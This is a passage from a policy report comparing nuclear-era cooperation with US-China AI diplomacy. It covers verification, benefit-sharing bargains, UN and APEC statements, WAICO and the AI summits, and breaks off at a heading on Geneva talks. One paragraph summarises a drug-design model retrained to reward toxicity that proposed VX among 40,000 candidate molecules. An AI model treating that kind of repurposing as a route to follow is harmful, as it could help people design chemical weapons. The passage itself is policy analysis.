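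Civilian nuclear work recovered first. In 2006 the US government endorsed a sale of Westinghouse reactors to China, and American national laboratories later cooperated with Chinese institutes on advanced designs. In 2018 the Trump administration heavily restricted this trade, citing theft and possible military use. Since then, NTI, an American non-profit, and two Chinese bodies have organized several unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts on nuclear security. These meetings restore some of the conversation, but not the access to weapons sites that Yang had arranged.

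### Which AI safety work could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues examined whether cooperation between rivals in four areas of technical AI safety could advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm. In each area, the risk depends a good deal on the particular task.

| Area | Less risky work | More risky work |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computation a training run used | Building checks into chips, which may require detailed knowledge of the hardware |
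| Protocols | Defining an AI incident and how to report it | Writing detailed practices for national security uses |
| Infrastructure | General software for running safety tests | Sharing a computing cluster |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model gives false or biased answers | Testing its skill at cyberattacks |

They think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, although they don't advise against the other two. Verification mostly confirms claims a developer has already made, so it need not reveal how to build a better model. Protocols usually record what both sides already know. Infrastructure such as a computing cluster, by contrast, can be used to train dangerous systems as well as safe ones. Evaluations require methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, and those methods can also make the model more useful. For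 example, telling a model to think step by step began as one such method, and some developers now build it into their products.

Even the easier areas have problems. A government could hide a flaw in a jointly built monitoring device and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors might also learn about a data centre's security while counting its chips. The danger with protocols is more political, since states and companies often try to write international standards that favour themselves.

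RAND is more cautious and thinks it may be safer to avoid technical matters. Much safety research also improves capabilities. Training a model on human ratings, for instance, can make it follow Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values, and research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Chinese researchers would probably make most of the same discoveries eventually, but RAND thinks even a few months' lead could matter. It prefers subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might learn something there too, because China's AI regulations already require developers to report incidents.

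The two positions differ mainly on verification research. RAND's advice would keep leakage low, but it would also delay the research most needed for a limit on frontier training. The nuclear record supports Bucknall and colleagues on this point, because the threshold treaty was delayed for years by a lack of measurements that the two sides could have made together much earlier.

### Are health and farming models safer to share?

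The four risks that Bucknall and colleagues described also apply to joint health and farming models, which they did not assess. Suppose American and Chinese hospitals trained a diagnostic model together. Engineers would see how their counterparts cleaned data and ran large training jobs, and both skills are useful for frontier AI. The patient records would be sensitive, and a participant could tamper with the model so that it missed certain diseases. A model trained on genetic data might help someone design a pathogen.

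A crop model is probably safer, but detailed field data could reveal a failing harvest, which some governments would rather hide. A shared computing cluster would also be as easy to misuse as one built for safety research.

What the partners exchange therefore matters more than whether the subject sounds harmless. Sending finished forecasts or crop advice to another country gives away very little. Training a large medical model together could easily give away more than agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, which doesn't require anyone to open a model or a database. This weakens the usual argument for starting with everyday applications, which is that they are safer to share. They still help patients and farmers, whatever happens to the safety talks.

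### Who is already talking

American and Chinese AI researchers have little need for a weather project to bring them together. They already write more AI papers with each other than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American safety papers have no foreign author.

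The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a track II series, bring together Western and Chinese scientists and have produced several joint statements. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, participants recommended research on verification. This resembles Pugwash in 1962, when scientists proposed a technical idea that only governments could adopt. An interim scientific report on advanced AI, published in May 2024, was closer to the Conference of Experts because 30 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to it. But the report reviewed existing research and did not have to settle any measurement on which a treaty depended.

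Governments have mostly tested AI jointly with friendly countries. The American and British AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities, jointly examined OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. An international network of such institutes then ran a pilot exercise with British and Singaporean software. Neither China nor Russia was a member when the network first met in November 2024. Two months later, RAND noted that China had no single official counterpart to the American institute, but that several Chinese organizations were doing similar work and some of their leading staff shared the concern about global risks.

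## Can shared benefits buy acceptance of safety rules?

The governments in that network joined because they already wanted the tests. Most other governments have no frontier developer to test, and may see little point in safety rules written by countries that have one. They might still accept the rules in return for something they want, such as computing power or medical software. A deal like this needs little trust, since either side can stop delivering if the other stops. Governments have been trying such deals with nuclear energy since the 1950s.

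### Reactors for inspections

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Countries with nuclear weapons would give the agency weapons-grade uranium, which it would distribute for farming, medicine and other civilian uses (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Age Timeline*, 1993). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became the uranium bank he had proposed, and most reactors and fuel went directly from one government to another.

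*Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown 2012) describes the IAEA's two main jobs. Through safeguards, its inspectors check that nobody diverts material from civilian plants to weapons. Through technical cooperation, it helps members use nuclear science, for example to treat cancer or control insect pests. Some of these projects have also dealt with the fuel cycle, from mining uranium to handling spent fuel.

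The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, turned this into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament.

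Historians in a forum published by H-Diplo/ISSF think it is too simple to describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a fair exchange, because the superpowers also colluded to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty now has about 190 members, but most of them never had a weapons programme to give up, so the size of the membership is little evidence of how far the offer of reactors persuaded countries to accept the treaty's limits.

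### What the suppliers asked for

Early nuclear aid came with weak conditions. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor in return for a promise of peaceful use, with no inspections, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. The United States aided Iran's nuclear program from 1957 to 1979. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, explains that Washington wanted to strengthen the alliance and influence Iran's oil pricing. He finds that suppliers typically use nuclear aid to gain cooperation, but often on matters other than nuclear restraint.

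The conditions became stricter after the Indian test. Miller (2017) recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that from 1978 the United States would export only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, adopted the same rule in 1992.

South Korea shows what such pressure could achieve. It joined the NPT in 1975 and early the next year gave up plans to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from spent fuel. The United States had threatened both South Korea's supply of reactors and the wider relationship, including the alliance that protected it from the North. The threat to the reactor supply alone might not have been enough.

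India refused to join the NPT, lost most of its access to foreign nuclear technology, and built more bombs. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, after India agreed to open some of its civilian reactors.

Suppliers have also struggled to agree on what to withhold. Enrichment and reprocessing plants can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the suppliers to stop selling this technology to countries that did not already have it. They could not agree, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the Obama administration tried to set similar terms one country at a time. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) discusses American deals that required Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates to give up making nuclear fuel, but describes US policy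 as a whole as far from steadfast. The Washington think tank CNAS now considers the United States less able to use civil nuclear sales in this way.

The IAEA's aid has been a weak source of pressure. India and Pakistan received it without joining the NPT. The Agency's board suspended aid to North Korea in 1994 and some projects in Iran in 2007. North Korea left the Agency within days, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Neither country's leaders were likely to give up a possible bomb for help with crops and hospitals.

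### How a civilian programme can help build a bomb

A civilian nuclear programme trains physicists and engineers who could later work on weapons, and its reactors produce plutonium. The programme also gives a government an innocent reason to buy sensitive equipment, and creates a group of officials who may later campaign for a bomb because it would bring them money and prestige.

The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in Tehran, enriched uranium to run it, and "hot cells" (shielded rooms where technicians can handle radioactive material and separate plutonium). Between 1988 and 1992, Iranian scientists secretly practised separating plutonium from fuel pellets they had irradiated in the reactor.

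How often this happens is disputed. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

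*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation, the most widely available source of nuclear aid, which earlier studies had ignored. It found that countries receiving the agency's help with the fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Part of the reward for not building a bomb therefore seems to have gone to countries that were more likely to try to build one. But a government that already wanted a bomb would have had a good reason to ask for this help, and researchers can't easily tell how much of the link comes from such requests.

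Matthew Kroenig was one of four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). He had found a link between proliferation and a much narrower kind of aid, namely enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build nuclear weapons, for example if scientists use their foreign training to find better jobs abroad.

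Miller compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. In a given year, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25 per cent for a country without one. When he also counted reactors under construction, countries with reactors had the higher chance, at 0.51 per cent compared with 0.20 per cent. These percentages come from only about 15 new weapons programmes, so one or two cases could change them substantially. After Miller accounted for wealth and industry, countries with reactors built or under construction had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Countries with an industrial base had 7.2 times the odds of those without one.

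Countries that tried to build a nuclear bomb succeeded about as often with a nuclear energy programme (four of nine) as without one (three of eight).

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be largely right, because they measured different things. Miller left out research reactors, the kind of aid that helped India and Iran. He also gives political reasons why power reactors rarely led to bombs, which are that they attract inspectors and spies and make a country dependent on imported fuel. Only twelve countries produce fuel for the most common type of reactor. His result therefore applies to aid that came with monitoring and could be cut off, and it doesn't show that the technology was harmless in itself.

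The monitoring had gaps too. After Israel bombed Iraq's French-supplied reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly turned to enriching uranium. Two years later, the CIA could not identify a weapons programme and thought Iraq would need another foreign reactor to build a bomb. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from a bomb.

### What AI proposals would offer

Several proposals would offer AI benefits alongside safety rules, but they differ in how closely they link the two. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty limiting the computation used to train AI, commits its members to work "in good-faith" on distributing the benefits of safe AI around the world. It sets no amount or deadline. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers did too little to keep a similarly worded promise.

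*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes a more specific funding proposal. AI development funds, set up through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks, would pay for research, infrastructure and public data in poorer countries. The paper also calls for international coordination of computing power, data, algorithms and chips, partly to prevent misuse and partly to make access fairer. The funds are mainly meant to correct underinvestment, which is a good reason to pay for them whether or not the recipients accept safety rules.

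*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews many such plans, links shared benefits to safety rules more closely. It argues that shared technology could attract states that are behind in AI. It also cites a suggestion by Dennis and others that leading states might like this too, because it could increase their share of the world market. Another plan it describes, by Trager and others, is for an international organization that would certify whether states meet safety standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both took part, staying out could become very expensive.

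This plan would exclude countries as well as reward them, much as the nuclear suppliers did. It could also cause more resentment, since a country that had no say in the standards might lose access to software its hospitals already use.

Giving a country a model may not be an attractive enough offer by itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* lists poor internet access, scarce computing power and a lack of trained people among the barriers that keep poorer countries from benefiting. A package that addressed these barriers would be worth more to the recipient, but computing power and trained people are also what a country needs to start developing its own AI.

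### When would a state keep its side?

Suppose a state could gain G by breaking the rules, and other states would catch it with probability d and then cut off future benefits worth V. If losing those benefits is the only penalty, the state will keep the rules as long as G is less than d × V.

In an invented example, a country with no frontier developer could earn 2 by letting a foreign company train a banned model on its territory. The country receives shared benefits worth 10, which it would lose if caught. With a 50 per cent chance of being caught, it would expect to lose 5 by cheating, so it complies. If that chance fell to 10 per cent, it would expect to lose only 1 and would take the company's money. Verification is therefore still needed for shared benefits to secure compliance.

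A leading AI power might gain 50 from the same violation. With a 50 per cent chance of being caught, it would comply only if the benefits were worth more than 100.

V includes only what the supplier can still withhold. A clinic that sends scans to a foreign data centre for analysis loses the service if the supplier ends it, whereas a clinic with its own copy of the model can keep using it. Remote access is therefore more like reactor fuel, which a country has to keep buying. But because the supplier can cut off access, governments may be reluctant to make their hospitals depend on it.

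Other suppliers also reduce V. Several companies already publish capable models that anyone can download, and China offers AI training to developing countries. Gheorghe predicts in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that as the world becomes multipolar, the great powers will find it hard to regulate nuclear sales together, so more countries will acquire nuclear weapons. AI suppliers would face a similar temptation to win customers by requiring fewer safety rules.

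Advanced chips are harder to replace, because very few companies can make them. In December 2023 G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American partners and chips. So access to computing power can win real concessions. But this concession was meant to keep technology away from a rival, and governments will probably be tempted to use the same bargaining power for trade or alliances rather than safety, as Washington did with Iran.

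### Which gifts are harmless?

A weather model can't design a virus, but many other civilian applications have more in common with dangerous ones. Some of the clearest examples are in biology.

| Civilian use | What it has in common with a dangerous use |
|---|---|
| Spotting crop disease in photographs | Very little, apart from general skill in training models |
| Reading X-rays | Training skills and sensitive patient data, but little knowledge of pathogens |
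| Tracking an epidemic through virus genomes | Genetic data, and knowledge of which mutations help a virus spread |
| Designing drugs and vaccines | Models that predict what molecules and proteins will do, and the laboratory skills to test them |
| Answering questions from doctors or farmers | Possibly the whole model, if it is a general one |

A model that designs medicines may need only a small change to design poisons. Scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, normally penalized their model for proposing toxic molecules. In an experiment published in 2022, they rewarded it for toxicity instead, and in less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists did not make any of these substances, which would have required materials, equipment and chemical skill. But a country that received the model to develop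 medicines would also have received most of the software needed to design such molecules.

Developers can leave some of the dangerous material out of a model's training data. The Arc Institute in California did this with its DNA model Evo 2, excluding viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. This makes the model less useful for designing such viruses, but also for some vaccine work. Anyone with a copy could try to train it further on the missing genomes.

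The last row of the table may become the most important one. A "low-risk" farming assistant used to be a small program for questions about crops. It can now be a general frontier model with instructions to talk about farming, and someone with a full copy could remove the instructions and ask about pathogens or computer break-ins.

Suppliers could reduce these risks by keeping the model and sending only its answers. Russia does something similar at Iran's Bushehr power station, where it provides the fuel and takes back the spent fuel, which contains plutonium. An AI supplier could run the drug model in its own data centre, check requests and refuse suspicious ones. Recipients would then have to let a foreign government see what their scientists were working on, which many would dislike.

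### Two states that can build their own

Most of this applies poorly to the United States and China. Each can train its own models for medicine and farming, so the other's versions would be convenient but not essential.

Chips are the main exception. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, and could offer more of them in return for limits on training. But China could use those chips to train frontier models, so supplying them would add to the danger that the limits were meant to reduce. The United States could instead offer access to chips in monitored data centres that it could switch off, but China would be unlikely to let its AI industry depend on them.

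The NPT never solved this problem for the nuclear powers either. It offered other countries technology in exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs. But the two rivals did work together on the rules for everyone else. They presented identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, during the Vietnam War, because neither wanted more nuclear powers. Washington and Beijing might similarly agree on conditions for selling chips and models to other countries, if they worried more about dangerous AI spreading than about losing customers.

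## What have today's partnerships on everyday uses of AI produced?

In 2024 the United States and China endorsed each other's UN resolutions on spreading the benefits of AI. On 21 March the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored, including China. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure, and the United States was one of more than 140 co-sponsors. The two countries have not agreed on conditions for selling chips or models to other countries.

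Both resolutions passed without a vote. They deal only with civilian AI, are not legally binding and provide no funding, so governments gave up almost nothing by supporting them. The American resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, but it sets no limits on frontier AI.

In May 2024, between the two resolutions, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November to hold talks, so the resolutions did not lead to that meeting.

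### From consensus to a recorded vote

In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again without a vote. The panel's 40 members review research on AI's opportunities and risks, and the dialogue brings all 193 UN member states together with companies and researchers.

This consensus lasted six months. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and objected that the panel overreached its mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia, the Philippine Inquirer reported.

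The United States had co-sponsored China's resolution only 19 months earlier. Since then Donald Trump had replaced Biden, and his administration had rejected any central role for the UN in governing AI. The United States had given up nothing to cooperate earlier, and it lost very little by stopping.

The UN Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States took part at working level, with a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, called for a focus on capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI (Xinhua, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*, 2026). Both governments therefore emphasized the benefits of AI, but they disagreed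 about who should provide them.

The organizers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This matters because only governments can sign a frontier safety agreement.

The scientific panel presented its preliminary report at the same meeting and warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. Tanner and colleagues summarize a later discussion in which some participants thought the report had taken the UN beyond capacity-building into safety. This is probably the closest the UN's work on AI has come to carryover. But the Assembly had asked the panel from the beginning to assess risks, so the panel did not come to safety through earlier work on benefits. Its chairs also declined to recommend policies, to protect the panel's reputation for neutrality.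 The panel has a three-year term, while the dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

### What the UN's technical agencies have made

The UN's specialized agencies have produced practical tools. In 2018 the Food and Agriculture Organization and researchers at Penn State University introduced Nuru, a phone assistant that checks photographs of maize for damage by the fall armyworm, a caterpillar that had recently spread across Africa. It works offline, so farmers without an internet connection can use it. This is the kind of practical cooperation Mitrany advocated, but the people who build such tools rarely have any influence over frontier AI.

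Cooperation on health AI is a little closer to what a frontier agreement would need. From 2018 to 2023, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) ran a group that worked out how to test medical AI systems. In 2024, the WHO also published guidance on using large general-purpose models in health care, which advised governments to require independent audits of widely used models after release. A frontier agreement would need independent auditors too, but they would check whether a model could help people build weapons rather than whether it gives bad medical advice, and they would often have to do so before its release. The health partnership lost one of the two rivals in January 2026, when the United States left the WHO over complaints unrelated to AI, about the organization's handling of Covid-19 and the size of American payments.

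The World Meteorological Organization has pilot projects that use AI to predict the next few hours of weather. But the best example of American and Chinese weather models running side by side is at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which since 2023 has published experimental forecasts made with models from Huawei, Google DeepMind and the American chip company Nvidia. Forecasters can compare the results every day. The developers had already released their models, so their governments did not have to negotiate anything. The arrangement has had no visible effect on the dispute over advanced chips, although Nvidia and Huawei are both central to it.

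The ITU holds the annual AI for Good summit in Geneva. In July 2026 it started a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state, the chief executive of Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission's first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. It puts senior people from frontier companies in regular contact with governments, though its subject so far has little to do with frontier risk.

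A smaller event at the same summit, a workshop on testing AI, may be more useful for safety. There, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, invited organizations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating large models. A frontier agreement would need shared tests, among other things. But this was only an invitation, and Bucknall and colleagues found that how safely rivals can work together on tests depends on which abilities they test.

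### China's training places and storm warnings

China has the largest programme aimed explicitly at sharing everyday AI with poorer countries. In September 2024, its foreign ministry published the *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All*, which it presented as a way to carry out the Chinese-led UN resolution. That December, China and Zambia formed a group of sympathetic governments at the UN. China released a progress report at a forum in Xiong'an in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

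In July 2026 China promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years (Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026)). If about 130 countries shared them equally, each would get seven or eight a year. This could help a small ministry that has no AI specialists, but it is unlikely to change a country's foreign policy. China's planning agency has also published case studies of the country's AI cooperation for three years running, with ten in the latest collection (China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026)). The government chooses which cases to include, so they are likely to be successes.

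The programme closest to the weather project is MAZU, an early-warning system that China's meteorological service launched in July 2025. It combines weather observations with AI forecasts to warn of floods, storms and other hazards. Chinese officials said at the launch that about 35 countries and regions in Asia and Africa had tried the version for cities. Better warnings would be worth having even if they did nothing for arms control, but the number of users does not show how many warnings arrived earlier because of the system, or whether people acted on them. An evaluation should measure those things first.

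The US government can learn little about China's intentions from any of this, since even a government that planned to cheat on a safety agreement would want grateful partners in Africa and customers for its technology. Tanner and colleagues summarize a discussion in which participants suggested that China had done more to build other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than by making diplomatic promises. But Chinese companies have commercial reasons to release those models.

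### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent international body for AI. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

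China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to do so. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China would keep working to make the organization operational and concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South. WAICO was therefore still being set up in November, and its founders had not announced a budget or a first project.

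WAICO's founding agreement commits it to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but the foreign ministry's account mentions no tests, inspections or limits. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed WAICO at its launch and argued that a few countries or companies can't be left to govern AI alone (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Tanner and colleagues report that speakers at their discussion were more critical. The speakers noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and they thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments.

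The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026. The State Department planned grants of $1 million to $50 million, starting with a scheme to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, which suggests it saw no need to choose between them.

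Competition for influence in poorer countries helped bring in money for the smallpox campaign, and it may now do the same for better hospitals or flood warnings. But the two groups do not bring American and Chinese officials together, and some participants in the discussion worried that the groups would jointly reinforce the idea of an AI world divided into two camps. If so, generous programmes on everyday AI would make a frontier agreement slightly harder to reach.

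### Both rivals at Chengdu

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) is a better test because the United States and China both belong to it. China hosted APEC in 2026, and more than 500 representatives attended two weeks of meetings on digital technology and AI in Chengdu that July. All parties agreed to the joint statement that ministers adopted on 23 July, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026).

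The statement (APEC 2026) covers internet access, digital skills, public services, small businesses, investment and open-source software. Ministers encourage their governments to promote AI in manufacturing, farming and services by sharing policies and experience. They offer no money, set no deadlines, and acknowledge that members approach AI policy differently. Sharing of AI knowledge and technology is to be voluntary and "on mutually acceptable terms", so no member has to share anything it wants to keep to itself.

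Only two of the 18 paragraphs deal mainly with risks. Ministers acknowledge data breaches, the deliberate misuse of AI and, with particular concern, online scams. They encourage voluntary exchanges on cybersecurity, data protection, standards and children's online safety. They do not mention AI-designed weapons, loss of human control or tests of frontier AI.

The AI forum the next day produced APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). It begins with the "secure development and deployment" of AI, then deals mostly with reliable infrastructure, data flows and consumer trust. Participants said that the next challenge had shifted from developing more powerful models to putting the technology to use (APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026)). Less than three weeks earlier, the UN panel had reported that the length of software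 tasks AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind.

China seems to have hoped for stronger texts. In *Cooperation in Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a plan it submitted to APEC officials in May, it expected the forum to produce an "Action Initiative on AI Development" and a later data meeting to produce an "Initiative on Data for Growth". Instead, the forum issued a statement and the data meeting ended with a chair's statement. None of these documents explains the change. Perhaps some members would not accept initiatives in China's name, or the hosts may have chosen a safer title.

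The American contribution is harder to trace, because neither APEC's event page nor China's plan identifies a workshop led by the United States. The event page lists workshop topics such as AI for small businesses, data infrastructure, online safety and public understanding of AI. China's plan names Chinese agencies as hosts of the main events.

American officials had taken part in the earlier meetings of China's APEC host year. In February, the United States used them to promote American AI, with a $20 million fund, while a State Department spokesperson accused Chinese AI of spreading propaganda and censorship (The Express Tribune (2026)). In May, a State Department official responsible for cyberspace and digital policy helped lead the delegation to Shanghai (Quaggin (2026), in *US confirms delegation to Apec meeting in China*). The United States therefore took part partly to win customers,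 so its attendance is very weak evidence of growing trust.

China's industry ministry went further than the joint statement by promising to work with APEC members on mutual recognition of standards and on joint risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response (SESEC, *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2026). If the United States accepted, this could become an incident-reporting arrangement, one of the more modest kinds of frontier safety agreement. So far it is a Chinese offer, and the ministry has not said which incidents it would report.

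The best argument for Chengdu is that it gave officials a reason to meet. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which hosted the AI forum, also regulates chatbots and other generative AI, so its staff know about systems that a frontier agreement would cover. APEC's digital economy group has promised further discussions on AI. An American who met the right Chinese regulator in Chengdu could perhaps call that person after an AI accident. This would support the weak claim, that cooperation keeps channels open, but nobody has yet shown that Chengdu produced such a contact.

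### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits began with frontier risk and added AI's benefits to the agenda later, which is the reverse of the order that advocates of low-risk cooperation propose.

| Summit | American and Chinese support for the main government statement | Main result on frontier AI | Main result on benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Both | A shared warning about serious harm, and an international scientific report | Little |
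| Seoul, May 2024 | United States only | Safety promises from 16 companies | Innovation and inclusion joined the agenda |
| Paris, February 2025 | China only | Little that was new | A foundation for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Both | Little beyond voluntary exchanges | Voluntary commitments on wider access and on testing AI in more languages |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed without first running a joint programme on AI for farming or health. This fits the rival view that governments can address such dangers without cooperating on low-risk uses first. But they signed only a declaration, and China was not part of the arrangement for testing new models that a smaller group of governments and companies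 discussed on the second day.

The Seoul summit suggests that an agenda can be broader without weakening work on safety. The hosts gave innovation and inclusion the same prominence as safety, yet 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they had set. These promises came from companies, not states, and no government could enforce them. China's government did not sign the ministers' statement.

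Attention to safety fell much further at the Paris summit. The French hosts concentrated on jobs, culture, energy use and AI in the public interest. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain complained that the statement did not deal adequately with national security or give enough practical detail on global governance.

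The Indian hosts of the New Delhi meeting called it an "impact" summit and organized it around people, the planet and progress. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China. So a programme centred on benefits brought the two governments back to the same text, which the Paris summit had failed to do. Getting that agreement meant accepting a text with few obligations, and its references to secure and trustworthy AI would not require any developer to delay or change a model.

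The organizers of the later summits have a reasonable case. Governments without a frontier developer worry more about whether people can afford AI or use it in their own language. At a summit devoted to dangerous models, they would spend their time on rules for a few foreign companies. If they help shape AI policy and benefit from it, they may be more willing to support safety rules later. Their support could matter because a developer could move to a country that hasn't accepted the rules.

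Critics reply that the broader agenda takes time from an increasingly urgent problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted more attention to security risks and the pace of AI progress. The UN panel's figures partly support the critics, since the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. Those two governments could therefore limit most of the largest training runs, while a declaration by 80 others would limit very few.

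The summits do not show that attention to benefits caused the decline in attention to safety. The new American administration disliked international AI regulation and would probably have opposed a strong safety text in Paris whatever else was on the agenda. Safety work also continued elsewhere. A new edition of the scientific report begun at Bletchley came out before the New Delhi summit, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let an American government centre evaluate their models before release. But the summits spent less of their time on frontier risk, and two years of adding benefits to the programme did not produce stronger commitments between states on that risk.

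### Nobody has measured the carryover

No published study measures whether any of these partnerships made a frontier safety agreement more likely. Organizers instead count delegates, signatures, training places and countries that have tried a system. Most of these figures would be the same whether or not the partnerships had changed anyone's opinion of a rival.

Some effects would be fairly easy to measure. China could survey officials before and after its courses, and admit applicants in random order when there were too many. Researchers could then compare officials who had attended with those still waiting, looking at which safety rules they supported and whether they had since contacted a foreign counterpart. This would show whether training changes the views and contacts of officials in poorer countries, but not whether Washington and Beijing trust each other more, because hardly any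 of the students would be American.

For the two rivals, researchers could keep a list of everyone who attended the Chengdu meeting and similar ones, and check how many later took part in talks on frontier AI. They could also look for shared definitions or tests that moved from one setting to the other.

Close observers seem to expect little from these meetings without direct work on the dangers of AI. Participants in the July 2026 discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial that autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems. Their examples were responding to incidents involving models that anyone can download and reporting the risks AI poses to the financial system.

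## How did the United States and China come to discuss frontier AI risks?

Two months before that discussion, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. By the end of September 2026, the two governments had also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. A hotline is the most modest kind of frontier safety agreement, but this is the first such agreement between the two leading AI powers, so its history is the most direct test of whether cooperation on low-risk applications leads to frontier safety agreements.

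### Geneva and the nuclear statement

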